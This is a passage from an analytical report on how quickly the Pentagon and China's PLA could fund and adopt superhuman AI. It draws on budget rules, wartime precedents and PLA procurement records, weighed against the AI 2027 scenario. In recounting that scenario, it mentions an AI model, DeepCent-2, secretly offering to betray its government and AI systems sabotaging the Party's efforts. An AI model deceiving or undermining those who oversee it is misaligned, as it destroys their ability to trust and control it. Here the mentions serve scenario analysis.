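A determined defense secretary could get funding sooner. Senior leaders can change a request until officials lock the budget database, so in December 2027 there might still be time to add funding for the AI to the fiscal 2029 budget. They would have to cut something else to stay within the Pentagon's total. Congress could also add the money in the spring or summer. In either case, the funding could arrive on 1 October 2028, ten months after the AI. In AI 2027, Agent-5 would have enough sponsors by then.

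### When Congress is late

If Congress has not passed a full-year budget by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps most spending at the previous year's level for a limited time. The Pentagon has operated under a continuing resolution in 37 of the last 49 fiscal years, according to GAO (2026), so anyone planning a new programme can expect one about three years in four.

The current continuing resolution runs until 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Pentagon can't use the money to start new production or to raise production rates above fiscal 2026 levels. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* says the resolution also bars new multi-year purchases. Production of a new drone would therefore have to wait, and the maker of an existing one couldn't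 use the money to produce it faster than in fiscal 2026.

The budget for fiscal 2026 was about four months late. Funding lapsed for 42 days, and then a continuing resolution ran until 30 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. Forecast International's *Navigating the Post-Shutdown Defense Budget Landscape* (2026) reports that the President signed the Pentagon's full-year funding in early February, after another brief shutdown. A similar delay would lengthen the Army's programme from 22 months to 26.

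The Pentagon began the year with $382.4 billion that Congress had approved earlier and officials had not yet committed, so it was not short of cash during the lapse. But officials could use that money only for the purposes Congress had specified, such as a particular ship or research project. A new idea can therefore go unfunded because Congress has not approved it, even when hundreds of billions of dollars remain in other accounts.

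This makes continuing resolutions a much bigger obstacle to new weapons than to better software. The Pentagon could probably buy a superhuman model for Maven as a continuation of existing work. The commission found that some parts of the Pentagon interpret the ban on new starts very strictly and others don't, so approval might depend on which budget office handled the purchase. Congress can also make exceptions, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) counted four for particular programmes or initiatives in the November 2025 resolution. A Congress frightened of Chinese superintelligence could presumably add another quickly.

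### Faster routes

The Pentagon has several ways to buy things without going through the full acquisition process for major weapons. The table summarizes the main legal limits and gives rough durations.

| Route | Legal limit | Typical time | What it can't buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other transaction authority (OTA) agreement | Mainly research and prototypes; production can follow a successful prototype if companies competed for the original agreement | A few months to sign | Anything for which the Pentagon has no suitable money |
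| Software acquisition pathway | Managers must show usable software within a year of first committing funds | About a year, then regular updates | Ships, aircraft or large numbers of drones |
| Middle-tier acquisition | Managers should finish a prototype, or field a nearly ready system, within five years | Two to five years | Technology that needs long basic research |
| Reprogramming | Congress caps the yearly total, and its committees must approve large moves | Weeks to months | Items that Congress has already refused to fund |
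| Urgent operational needs | A commander must have a pressing need that the Pentagon can meet within two years, at less than the cost of a major programme | Months to two years | A lasting programme with its own budget, training and spares |

Reprogramming is the only one of these routes that provides money. The others speed up purchasing, but officials still need an appropriation that covers the purchase. In practice, officials combine the routes, for example by moving money from another programme, signing an OTA agreement and requesting a permanent budget later. If an AI appeared in December 2027, the Pentagon's main annual reprogramming request would go to Congress by the end of June 2028. That would be early enough for some purchases in mid-2028, though Congress has gradually tightened its control over these transfers.

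The software pathway suits AI best, because its managers expect to keep changing the product after delivery. In March 2025 the defense secretary made it the preferred route for all software in weapon systems. But GAO reports that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver software quickly, and software bought through a faster route must still wait for security approval.

Middle-tier acquisition works well when the technology is ready. The F-15EX fighter, an update of an old design, entered the pathway with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. Army officials didn't identify the technologies the XM30 infantry vehicle most depended on until seven years into the program, and several turned out to be immature. A superhuman AI might solve such engineering problems in weeks, which would make this pathway much more useful than its record suggests.

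The process for urgent operational needs is the closest thing to a wartime exception, and the Pentagon used it to buy mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq. It depends on a commander asking for something specific. A general request for superhuman AI would be difficult for a procurement officer to fill, at least until someone had tried the AI in an exercise.

### The OTA agreement in AI 2027

An OTA agreement was a good choice for OpenBrain's contract. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, aims to sign such agreements within 60 to 90 days. The Pentagon used one for OpenAI in June 2025, more than a year before the fictional contract. The next day, an official said more partnerships were coming, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*.

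Pentagon officials can sign a very large agreement without having the budget to match it. OpenAI's agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 at signing. Contract records from HigherGov, last updated in March 2026, still showed about $2 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling, and the planned end date had moved from July 2026 to June 2027. The Pentagon may also have paid OpenAI through other agreements, so this figure may not cover everything it bought.

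The DX rating only moves the Pentagon up a supplier's queue. The Pentagon normally reserves it for programmes of the highest national importance, such as nuclear missile submarines. The rating could help OpenBrain most if chips or electrical equipment were scarce, or if the Pentagon and commercial customers wanted the same computing power. It can't speed up security reviews or add to the budget.

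An OTA agreement also suits OpenBrain's contract, which keeps changing, because the two sides negotiate most of the terms and can rewrite them faster than those of a standard contract. But the Oversight Committee's power to shut down the company's best model goes far beyond buying a prototype, and the government would need OpenBrain's consent or stronger legal authority to get it.

Together, the OTA agreement and the rating could get OpenBrain's model to the Pentagon within months. The military would still have to find long-term funding, test the model, connect it to classified networks and train people to use it. The agreement can pay for some of that work as part of a prototype, but it can't require a military service to adopt the result. AI 2027 is therefore right to combine a quick contract with slow integration in 2026.

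### Twelve years for a major weapon

GAO's 12-year average for major programmes measures the time to a first usable capability. The 43 programmes that had reached that point took an average of 132 months, and another 17 were expected to take an average of 149 months.

The average leaves out some of the worst cases, including six programmes with no current delivery date. The Pentagon also cancelled the M-10 Booker, a light tank, after more than seven years of development, and the Navy cut its planned Constellation-class frigates from 20 to two after five years. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites that had taken more than 13 years and cost more than $7 billion.

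It would still be a mistake to estimate the date of military adoption by adding 12 years to the arrival of superintelligence. Programme officials told GAO that immature technology, faulty software and poor test results were among the causes of their delays, and a superhuman engineer could help with all of these. The 12-year average also covers the Pentagon's most expensive weapons. It is a reasonable guide for an entirely new class of submarine, but not for a chatbot or a cheap drone already in production.

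GAO measures time from the start of a programme, so its count may exclude some of the wait for a first budget. Even if a superhuman AI designed a missile in a week in December 2027, there might be no money to build it.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

After two years of work and more than 400 interviews, the Commission on PPBE Reform concluded in March 2024 that the budget process was too slow to respond to new threats and technologies. It also found that units rush to spend operating money before it expires at the end of the year, sometimes on low priorities. Old computer systems make it hard for officials to check where money has gone.

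The commission proposed replacing PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System. It would group the budget by military capability, so that leaders could see all the spending on, say, ground combat units in one place. Managers could move more money without asking Congress, and could carry 5 percent of their operating funds into a second year. The Pentagon could also start some new programmes during a continuing resolution.

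The new system would barely change the date in the Army example. Its guidance would be due in February of the year before the budget went to Congress, still 20 months before the fiscal year begins. An AI that appeared in December 2027 could influence the February 2028 guidance and receive funding in October 2029, the same month as under the present system. The commission's proposals would speed up funding mostly by allowing more flexibility after Congress had passed a budget. That priority seems sensible, because nobody can predict in February what an AI company will release the following autumn.

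Congress hasn't allowed new programmes to start under continuing resolutions, which is the change that would help them most. In January 2025 the Pentagon complained in its *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* that America's adversaries don't have to cope with long continuing resolutions that prohibit new starts. The resolution the President signed in September 2026 contains the usual prohibition.

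In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to rebuild its acquisition system around speed and to reform how the services agree on what a weapon must do. Under an accompanying strategy, the Pentagon would manage related weapons together as portfolios, use designs with replaceable parts wherever possible, and match the amount of testing to each programme. Portfolio managers should find it easier to drop a failing project and back a better one, which is useful when AI keeps changing what is possible.

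Congress supported much of this in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The act requires the defense secretary to ensure that the acquisition system delivers quickly and puts the needs of the equipment's users first. It also encourages portfolio management, competition and commercial products. But an authorization act sets policy, and most of the money comes from separate appropriations.

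There is little evidence yet that these reforms save time. GAO's July 2026 assessment relies mainly on data from 2025, so it is too early to be a fair test. GAO found that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim, and that most programmes it surveyed were not replacing acquisition staff who left. The Air Force's early CCA production contracts aren't evidence for the reforms, because that programme began almost two years before them.

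The November strategy discusses a possible new pathway for building, testing and delivering complete kill chains from commercial products within 24 months of a commander's request. That timeline, though ambitious for the Pentagon, would be about four times as long as the roughly six months between superintelligence and its military deployment in AI 2027's race ending.

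## Wartime acquisition: the Manhattan Project, MRAP vehicles and Ukraine's drones

A government that feared for its survival might set aside most of these budget rules, and both AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* imagine governments with that fear. During the Second World War, the United States built an atomic bomb in under three years, and during the Iraq war it bought thousands of mine-resistant trucks within months of making them a priority. Ukraine has put new drones into combat within weeks. In all of these cases, equipment arrived very quickly once leaders had committed to it, but that commitment could take years, and so could training and doctrine.

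### The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1945

Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took command of the Manhattan Project on 17 September 1942, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and a B-29 bomber dropped another on Hiroshima on 6 August. Moody (1995), in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, puts the cost at $2 billion. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The time from Groves's appointment to the bombing of Hiroshima was just under 35 months, about a quarter of the 12 years that a major Pentagon programme now takes on average.

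After Einstein's 1939 letter to the President, the government also spent about three years on preliminary work, roughly as long as the project itself took.

The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first atomic test. It could act so quickly because the Army Air Forces had prepared a unit, the 509th Composite Group, while scientists were still designing the weapon. The uranium bomb was too long for an ordinary B-29, so engineers modified some of the aircraft and the group learned to fly them. A naval officer from the Manhattan Project armed the bomb during the flight to Hiroshima. With the designers' help, one group of airmen was enough to destroy two cities. A single well-prepared unit might also be enough for some uses of superhuman AI, such as hacking.

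### Building an atomic force, 1945 to 1950

It took much longer to build a force that could do this repeatedly and without the scientists. An Army battalion at Sandia Base in New Mexico began learning to assemble bombs in the autumn of 1946. The scientists kept their distance at first, and the instructors were poorly trained. When explosive segments stuck together, the trainees tried to dissolve the adhesive with gasoline, and an expert from Los Alamos evacuated the building because a slight knock could have set off the mixture. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the battalion had still not held an actual trial assembly or a joint exercise with the airmen by June 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, had custody of the bombs and by early 1948 had not handed any to the armed forces.

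The bomber crews were not much better prepared. The Army Air Forces had created Strategic Air Command (SAC) in March 1946 to run their long-range bombers. At the end of 1947, when the government decided to build a strong atomic striking force, only two of SAC's 11 groups were ready for operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. To save on staff, SAC's leaders made crew members learn one another's jobs, which left less time for practising their own. The aviator Charles Lindbergh investigated at the Air Force's request and reported in September 1948 that crews flew too few realistic missions.

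Curtis LeMay took command the next month. In January 1949 he ordered all of SAC to simulate an attack on Dayton, Ohio, from 30,000 feet. The average error was 10,090 feet, almost two miles. Moody observes that a bomb that far off would have left the target at Hiroshima unscathed.

LeMay ended the cross-training, gave one unit at a time priority for people and equipment, and tested the crews hard. By April 1950 SAC had 512 bombers, half of them equipped to carry atomic bombs, according to a briefing by Montgomery (1950), a senior member of LeMay's staff. In June, nearly five years after Hiroshima and 20 months after LeMay arrived, SAC rehearsed the attack with its medium bombers. Sixty aircraft flew simulated atomic missions, and SAC estimated that 58 hit their targets.

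Doctrine also developed slowly. In September 1948 the government still had no formal policy on whether to use atomic weapons in a war. President Truman told his defense secretary that he would authorise their use if he had to, but he did not approve the paper on the subject. LeMay's staff presented a detailed plan for a single massive strike that December, more than three years after the first bomb. By 1953 SAC had nearly 160,000 people at 29 American bases and ten overseas, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The Emergence of the Strategic Air Command*.

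Peace explains much of the delay. Truman kept military budgets tight, and the Air Force would surely have moved faster if the Second World War had continued. But even with a determined commander and a high priority, SAC needed another 20 months to become competent with bombs and bombers it mostly already had. Adoption-capacity theory counts nuclear weapons among the innovations that require little reorganisation, so they should have been easy to adopt. A crash programme such as Aschenbrenner's Project might therefore find it easier to produce a new weapon, as the Manhattan Project had by 1945, than to make the armed forces competent with it, as SAC had become by 1950.

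### Mine-resistant trucks for Iraq

Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) vehicles are armoured trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect the blast of a roadside bomb. Experience in Iraq suggested that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008).

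Marine commanders asked for better protection as early as January 2004. On 17 February 2005 they sent an urgent request for 1,169 MRAP-type vehicles. In June the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace its Humvees in the war zone with an armoured version, and in August the office handling the MRAP request stopped working on the request. The armoured Humvee did not protect its crew well enough from bombs that exploded underneath it. Commanders asked for MRAPs again in May and July 2006, and the Marines signed a first contract late that year. On 2 May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAP the Pentagon's top acquisition priority.

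The delivery figures come from GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), and the running total includes the 77 vehicles delivered before May 2007.

| Month | Delivered | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 64 | 141 |
| June | 72 | 213 |
| July | 161 | 374 |
| August | 183 | 557 |
| September | 314 | 871 |
| October | 453 | 1,324 |
| November | 842 | 2,166 |
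| December | 1,189 | 3,355 |
| January 2008 | 929 | 4,284 |
| February | 1,428 | 5,712 |
| March | 1,285 | 6,997 |
| April | 1,042 | 8,039 |
| May | 1,082 | 9,121 |

In October 2007, less than six months after Gates's decision, the companies' total passed the 1,169 vehicles originally requested. The decision itself had come more than 26 months after the request. Delivering about 9,000 vehicles took 13 months, half as long as the wait for a decision. These figures slightly understate the time production took, because the first contracts came before Gates's decision, but the wait was still clearly the larger part of the lag. The delay also came during a war, while roadside bombs were killing the people who had asked for the vehicles.

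An internal Marine Corps study, which the Honolulu Advertiser covered in 2008, blamed the delay on cost. Officials at home saw the trucks, priced at up to $1 million each, as a threat to lighter vehicles they hoped to develop. Marine officials replied that no company could have supplied such a fleet quickly in 2005. They had a point, because even in June 2007 industry could make only about 1,000 suitable tyres a month, according to the Department of Defense (2007). That was enough for at most 250 vehicles, and the Pentagon wanted about 1,300. But the Pentagon solved the tyre shortage within months by paying for more capacity, which it could have started doing two years earlier.

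The Pentagon could move quickly in 2007 because the designs already existed. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the Pentagon had known about suitable vehicles before the insurgency began in 2003. The Marines gave contracts to nine companies, tested a few vehicles from each company that could supply them, and bought most of the fleet from five. Congress also provided about $20 billion through war budgets outside the normal cycle and approved moving another $1.6 billion from other programmes. Gates took charge himself through a task force that reported to him, and the programme had a DX rating, the same priority that OpenBrain's contract has in AI 2027. At a U.S. House hearing, a member contrasted Gates's direct involvement with his predecessor's lack of interest.

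The later stages went more slowly. GAO found in July 2008 that the Pentagon was still testing vehicles it had already sent to Iraq, and that every maker's design had shortcomings in reliability, handling or safety. The Pentagon had also bought more than 100 vehicles that it would never field. Each maker's truck needed its own parts and procedures, a new school for mechanics was just starting, and the plan for maintaining the fleet beyond its first two years was unfinished. Insurgents had meanwhile begun using bombs that could pierce heavier armour. These problems arose even though the truck did roughly the same job as the vehicle it replaced and required no new theory of war.

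### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine is a closer parallel to the scenarios, because its army has changed how it fights during a war for national survival, using drones and software that keep improving. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how this works. Charities and public fundraising can pay for what a unit needs within days. Brave1, a government programme, moves civilian technology such as drones and image-recognition software into combat within weeks. Developers work close to the units and send out software updates during the fighting. Russia adapts at a similar pace, and the maker of its Lancet attack drone responds to operators' complaints within weeks.

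Allies were able to expand deliveries quickly too. Britain sent Ukraine 10,000 drones in 2024 and 100,000 in 2025.

Ruzic contrasts the five to ten years that Western programmes take with their adversaries' adaptation cycles of six to 18 months. This exaggerates the gap, because the first figure is for developing a new system and the second is for changing one that troops already use. American forces can make quick changes too, as with Maven's overnight retraining. A weekly update is excellent evidence that soldiers and engineers are working well together, but little evidence of how long the army took to organise itself around drones.

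President Volodymyr Zelensky did not order the creation of a separate drone service, the Unmanned Systems Forces, until February 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion. By then much of the army was already flying drones. Ukrainian troops began using the Bumblebee, a drone whose AI can steer the last part of an attack, only in early 2025. It had made more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring.

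The drone service now does a great deal of the fighting. It hit 20,000 Russian troops in November and more than 50,000 over the autumn, or almost 17,000 a month, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) attributes 302,000 Russian casualties to drones of all kinds in 2026 by late October, or about 30,000 a month. If the two counts are comparable, a large share of drone strikes comes from outside the specialist service, which suggests that drones have spread through most of the army. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026) puts all Russian killed and wounded that month at 68,104, so the drone service alone would account for nearly 30 percent. These are Ukrainian wartime claims and may be too high, but only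 a very large error would make drones unimportant.

Drones still can't do everything. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, reports that the drone forces hit 437 Russian troops on 13 November, when the Russians attacked in fog, down from 688 the day before. Ukraine's defence minister expects robots to do all the fighting eventually, but nearly five years into the war people still hold the trenches.

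### How much a crisis shortens each stage

The last column below gives rough estimates based on these three cases and the American programmes described earlier. Most rows use one or two comparisons, so the figures are useful mainly for their order of magnitude.

| Step | Ordinary pace | Pace in a crisis | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to start | Varies too much to average | About 3 years for the bomb; over 2 years for MRAP | Little, until a senior leader acts |
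| Access to a new invention | 12 years for a major programme | Under 3 years for the bomb | About 4 times |
| Access to an existing design | About 2 years to get the money | 6 months for the first 1,169 MRAPs; weeks in Ukraine | 4 to 10 times, sometimes more |
| Operational use | Over 4 years for Maven after its first field use | 3 weeks after the first atomic test; weeks in Ukraine | 10 times or more, if a unit has prepared or the job is familiar |
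| Institutional footing | Over 9 years for Maven, and still partial | About 2 years for Ukraine to order a separate drone service | At most 4 or 5 times |
| Force-wide integration | About 15 years for US carriers, mostly in peacetime | About 4 years for drones in Ukraine | 3 or 4 times |

Urgency speeds up the early stages most, because money can buy extra factories, parallel designs and overtime. It helps less with the later stages, when mechanics still have to learn to maintain the new truck and bomber crews have to fly enough missions to discover that their bombs are landing two miles from the target.

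All three efforts also relied on earlier work that is missed when they are timed from the start of the crisis. American physicists already understood how a chain reaction might work, and a bomber that could carry the weapon was in development. The MRAP's designers had years of experience with mines. Ukraine could buy cheap civilian drones, and its volunteers had been flying them against Russian-backed forces since 2014. Ruzic thinks other countries can copy some of Ukraine's methods, such as sending engineers to work beside combat units, but not the public tolerance for risk that comes from facing an invasion.

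Another reason the estimates are probably too optimistic is that people study these programmes because they succeeded. The armoured Humvee was also an urgent wartime purchase with a working production line, and the Marines bought more than 2,900 of them in response to the request for MRAPs. The purchase was quick, but the Humvee was the wrong vehicle. Replicator had strong support from senior leaders and still delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. A government panicking about superhuman AI could likewise rush a flawed system into service, and then lose more time before anyone senior admitted the mistake, which took nearly two years in the Humvee's case.

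## How fast the People's Liberation Army could adopt advanced AI

The arms races in these scenarios also depend on how quickly China could put superhuman AI to military use. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Public documents give a fairly good picture of the AI the PLA wants to buy but very little information about what its units use, so any estimate of how fast it could adopt AI is rougher than those for the US military.

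### What the scenarios assume

The race ending of *AI 2027* covers Chinese military adoption in one sentence. In mid-2028, the Chinese AIs "are making the same argument" in Beijing that Agent-5 has made to American commanders. The scenario doesn't describe how the Chinese generals respond, but both countries have new arsenals by 2029.

The slowdown ending adds only part of a sentence on this subject. By June 2028, two months after the first American superintelligence, China has integrated superhuman AI into its military. Chinese leaders didn't fully trust their AIs at first, but by then the AIs have had time to prove their worth. Their trust is misplaced, and a month later their newest model, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space.

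AI 2027 compares the two countries' AI industries much more carefully than their armies. In August 2027, China has 10 percent of the world's computing power and American companies have 70 percent. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AIs make research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. The scenario gives no such figures for the armies. Chinese leaders in the story conclude that small differences in AI today will mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow, but that follows only if both armies adopt AI at about the same speed.

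*Situational Awareness* predicts that armed forces in general will integrate superhuman AI within a few years, a prediction that applies to the PLA as much as to the Pentagon. The lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner describes is in technology, and it would produce an equal military lead only if both sides adopted the technology equally fast.

### Doctrine, deadlines and civilian suppliers

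The PLA has told its officers for years that AI will decide future wars. Chinese doctrine divides modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation (modern machinery), informatisation (networks and data) and "intelligentisation" (AI and related technologies). *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) traces the push for the third phase to a 2017 speech by Xi Jinping. Liu Guozhi, a PLA lieutenant general, called this phase a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

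The doctrine also includes a specific role for AI. The PLA plans to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together, and it wants AI to help find the weak points. But Bresnick notes that the PLA had published no official guidance on how to fight an intelligentised war, and that it keeps the term vague on purpose. Officers know they are supposed to want AI, which should reduce resistance, but the doctrine is too vague for a battalion commander to train from.

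The Department of Defense's latest annual report on China's military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), judges that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In the race ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. China's deadline could slow adoption as well as speed it up. Commanders preparing to invade Taiwan would welcome better intelligence and targeting, but they'd have good reason not to reorganise their units just when those units were supposed to be ready.

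China's biggest advantage is probably its civilian technology companies. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government uses incentives such as subsidies and tax breaks to encourage them to adapt their products for the armed forces. The large state arms companies have struggled with AI, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou found in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) that the PLA's range of AI suppliers had widened. A Chinese company would presumably also find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse a military contract. However, in July 2024 the Party was still announcing reforms to spur fusion, without details or a timetable, which suggests that the policy had not been working as well as Party leaders wanted.

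Ruzic goes further, arguing that China combines Western technology with Russian speed. Besides fusion, he credits central control over technical standards and an industrial policy already active in peacetime. As an example, he describes a March 2026 exercise near Zhuhai in which a swarm of uncrewed L30 boats practised patrols and interceptions. These advantages are plausible, though he also credits China with unlimited defence budgets, which no country has. He acknowledges that he inferred his model of China from outside indicators because its institutions are opaque.

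### What 9,000 purchase requests reveal

The best evidence comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

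For many of the PLA's requests, suppliers had only three to six months after signing the contract to finish the work. Most requests involved small budgets, and none was for a major weapon. The PLA wanted software to find submarines from sonar data, predict political unrest and generate deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most targeting requests covered finding, locating and tracking targets, the first three of the six steps in the American targeting process.

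Some requests were for models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, or for advanced chips designed by the American companies NVIDIA and AMD. In October 2025, Taipei Times (2025) quoted a US State Department spokesperson who said DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The spokesperson represents a rival government and didn't name any units or tasks. Still, the claim and the requests together make it likely that some PLA staff could use a general-purpose model by then.

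The figure of 9,000 includes requests for virtual-reality equipment, smart manufacturing and data storage, so it isn't a count of AI weapons or even of AI models. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, analysed 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and found that AI made up a small fraction of the PLA's purchases. Comparing the two figures doesn't measure growth, because the newer study counts requests instead of contracts and covers two years instead of one. Outsiders can't easily check the newer figures, because the documents are no longer online and CSET doesn't cite them individually.

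The short deadlines are also less unusual than they look. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles, and American prototypes often move quickly until they need a budget, training and doctrine. The Chinese requests don't cover that later stage. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which projects worked or whether the PLA adopted the results.

The same three researchers sounded more confident a month later in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article. They wrote that their analysis shows the PLA "is delivering", and they expected its rapid experiments to keep the gap with the American military narrow. But their example is drone swarms that the PLA is still developing. They also describe a September 2025 parade that included uncrewed jets designed to fly beside crewed ones, much like the American CCA. The February report's caution seems wiser, because a parade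 is good evidence that China has built something but not that a squadron can fight with it.

### Data, networks and experience

Chinese specialists are often less impressed with the PLA than foreigners are. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. Criticising the PLA can damage a career, which makes their complaints more believable.

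Some of the complaints are basic. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military records some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Other authors found that the PLA keeps poor track of its data and struggles to share it between services. Its networks had trouble carrying large amounts of video, and parts of the force still relied on old, fragile data links. American officials have similar problems with their joint networks.

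Combat experience is harder to get, because China has not fought a war in more than four decades. It therefore has little combat data for training AI, and the authors worried that exercises were too small and too gentle to replace it. The PLA can learn from other people's wars, and it has requested software to translate Ukrainian documents and images quickly. But a Chinese brigade can't use reports from Ukraine to find out where its own procedures fail. Americans at least know how Maven behaved during a large bombing campaign.

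These articles are four to six years old, and many of their complaints about the AI itself, such as its inability to handle abstract concepts, are out of date. A superhuman model could also read scanned paper records in any handwriting, design better simulations and write software to connect incompatible databases. But people would still have to scan the records, officials would have to let one service see another's data, and factories would have to build new radios. China would still face roughly the same physical and political obstacles as the United States.

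Computing power is China's best-known weakness. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick writes that the country depends on foreign chips for its most advanced AI and that American export controls have slowed it somewhat. The PLA's requests for American chips support the claim of dependence. Yet the Pentagon's 2025 report found that China had been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025).

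A chip shortage would probably delay China's invention of superhuman AI more than its adoption by the armed forces, because running a model in a few headquarters takes far less computing power than training it. The shortage would matter more for cyber operations, where the side with more chips can run more copies of a model. China would struggle to match the hundreds of thousands of American cyber agents in AI 2027's slowdown ending if it also needed its chips for research.

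### Reorganisation and purges

China can reorganise its armed forces faster than the United States can. As part of reforms that began in 2015, it created the Strategic Support Force to handle space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. In 2024 it replaced it with the Information Support Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Aerospace Force. By contrast, the Pentagon needs Congress to pass a law before it can fully set up its Autonomous Warfare Command.

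But the PLA abolished one of its most important organisations for high-technology warfare less than ten years after creating it. Staff in the three new forces have had to work out who controls which networks and data, and AI projects that cross the new boundaries may need new sponsors. The reform could bring benefits by 2028 if it gives the PLA's networks a single capable manager. It also shows that leaders can reorganise the PLA without knowing whether the new structure will work better.

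Purges add to the disruption. According to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report describes widespread removals of generals and admirals, some not previously public. In the short run, new commanders have to learn their jobs, and an officer who has just seen a superior purged has little reason to risk a failed experiment. In the terms of adoption-capacity theory, this fear is likely to reduce the PLA's capacity for change. A purge might still help adoption in the long run if it removes generals who oppose AI or reduces the corruption that can ruin procurement programmes.

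### Would the Party let AI command?

Party leaders could use AI to get around officers they don't trust, which Probasco and colleagues think is one reason the PLA wants decision-support systems so much. In the Foreign Affairs article, they write that China's leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and fear that events will move too fast for it, so the PLA might be tempted to use AI in place of weak and inexperienced officers. Ruzic adds that an authoritarian government faces fewer demands for accountability and can tolerate more risk.

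However, Bresnick, one of the three CSET researchers, writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may prevent it from making good use of these systems. An AI that recommends a strike within seconds is of limited value if a colonel has to wait an hour for permission from superiors.

Many of the Chinese authors Bresnick studied were also reluctant to rely on AI. They worried that nobody could explain its decisions or fully control it, and that it might start or escalate a war, hit friendly forces or kill civilians. These authors don't make policy, and nobody knows how much influence they have. But their articles are evidence against the common idea that Chinese officers would give AI authority without hesitation.

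The Party also has reason to be careful because an AI whose loyalty nobody could verify would threaten its control of China more than an incompetent colonel does. The Pentagon's report lists that control first among the country's three "core interests", which are not open to compromise. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, a coup succeeds partly because China's own AI systems sabotage the Party's attempts to suppress the protests.

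The two views are more compatible than they seem, because "using AI for command" can mean either centralising decisions or delegating them. An AI in Beijing that combined reports from every unit would strengthen the leadership by letting it see more and depend less on generals, so the Party would probably adopt it eagerly. An AI aboard a submarine that could choose its own targets after losing contact would take decisions away from the leadership, and the Party's distrust of its officers gives it no reason to trust that AI more.

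Some of the PLA's requests fit the first pattern, including those for tools that scan people's online activity, score personnel by the dangerous websites they register on, and search financial data for signs of gambling. CSET can't always tell whether the targets are soldiers or civilians. If they are soldiers, the PLA is using AI to monitor its own personnel before it trusts AI with command.

The PLA might put a superhuman adviser in its top headquarters at least as quickly as the Americans do in the race ending, but be slower to let AI act alone at the front. This would be a serious handicap in a war with the United States, because American forces would try to cut the links between Beijing and its units. If they succeeded, inexperienced officers would be left with an AI that lacked permission to act. Beijing could grant that permission in advance, but it would have to accept the risk it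 most wants to avoid.

### How far the PLA has got

The dates below are much less certain than those for the American programmes. They cover general-purpose models except where the table mentions older AI.

| Stage | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Probably by October 2025 | Requests for DeepSeek models in 2024 or earlier; the State Department's statement; contracts for narrower AI date from 2020 at the latest |
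| Operational use | No clear public evidence | The L30 boats took part in an exercise; suspected Chinese hackers have used autonomous tools, but they may not belong to the PLA |
| Institutional footing | Partial | AI is central to official modernisation plans, but there was no public guidance on fighting with it by 2024 |
| Force-wide integration | Almost certainly not reached | China's goal of a "world-class" military is set for 2049 |

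The American military seems to be ahead at the second stage, since Central Command used Claude in a real war. But the gap may come partly from secrecy and partly from the United States having been at war while China has not. In 2023, Lee reported in *Overtaking on the Curve* that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones thought the PLA was far from any revolutionary use of AI. Later evidence shows far more experimentation but does not prove this judgement wrong.

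### If the two armies move at different speeds

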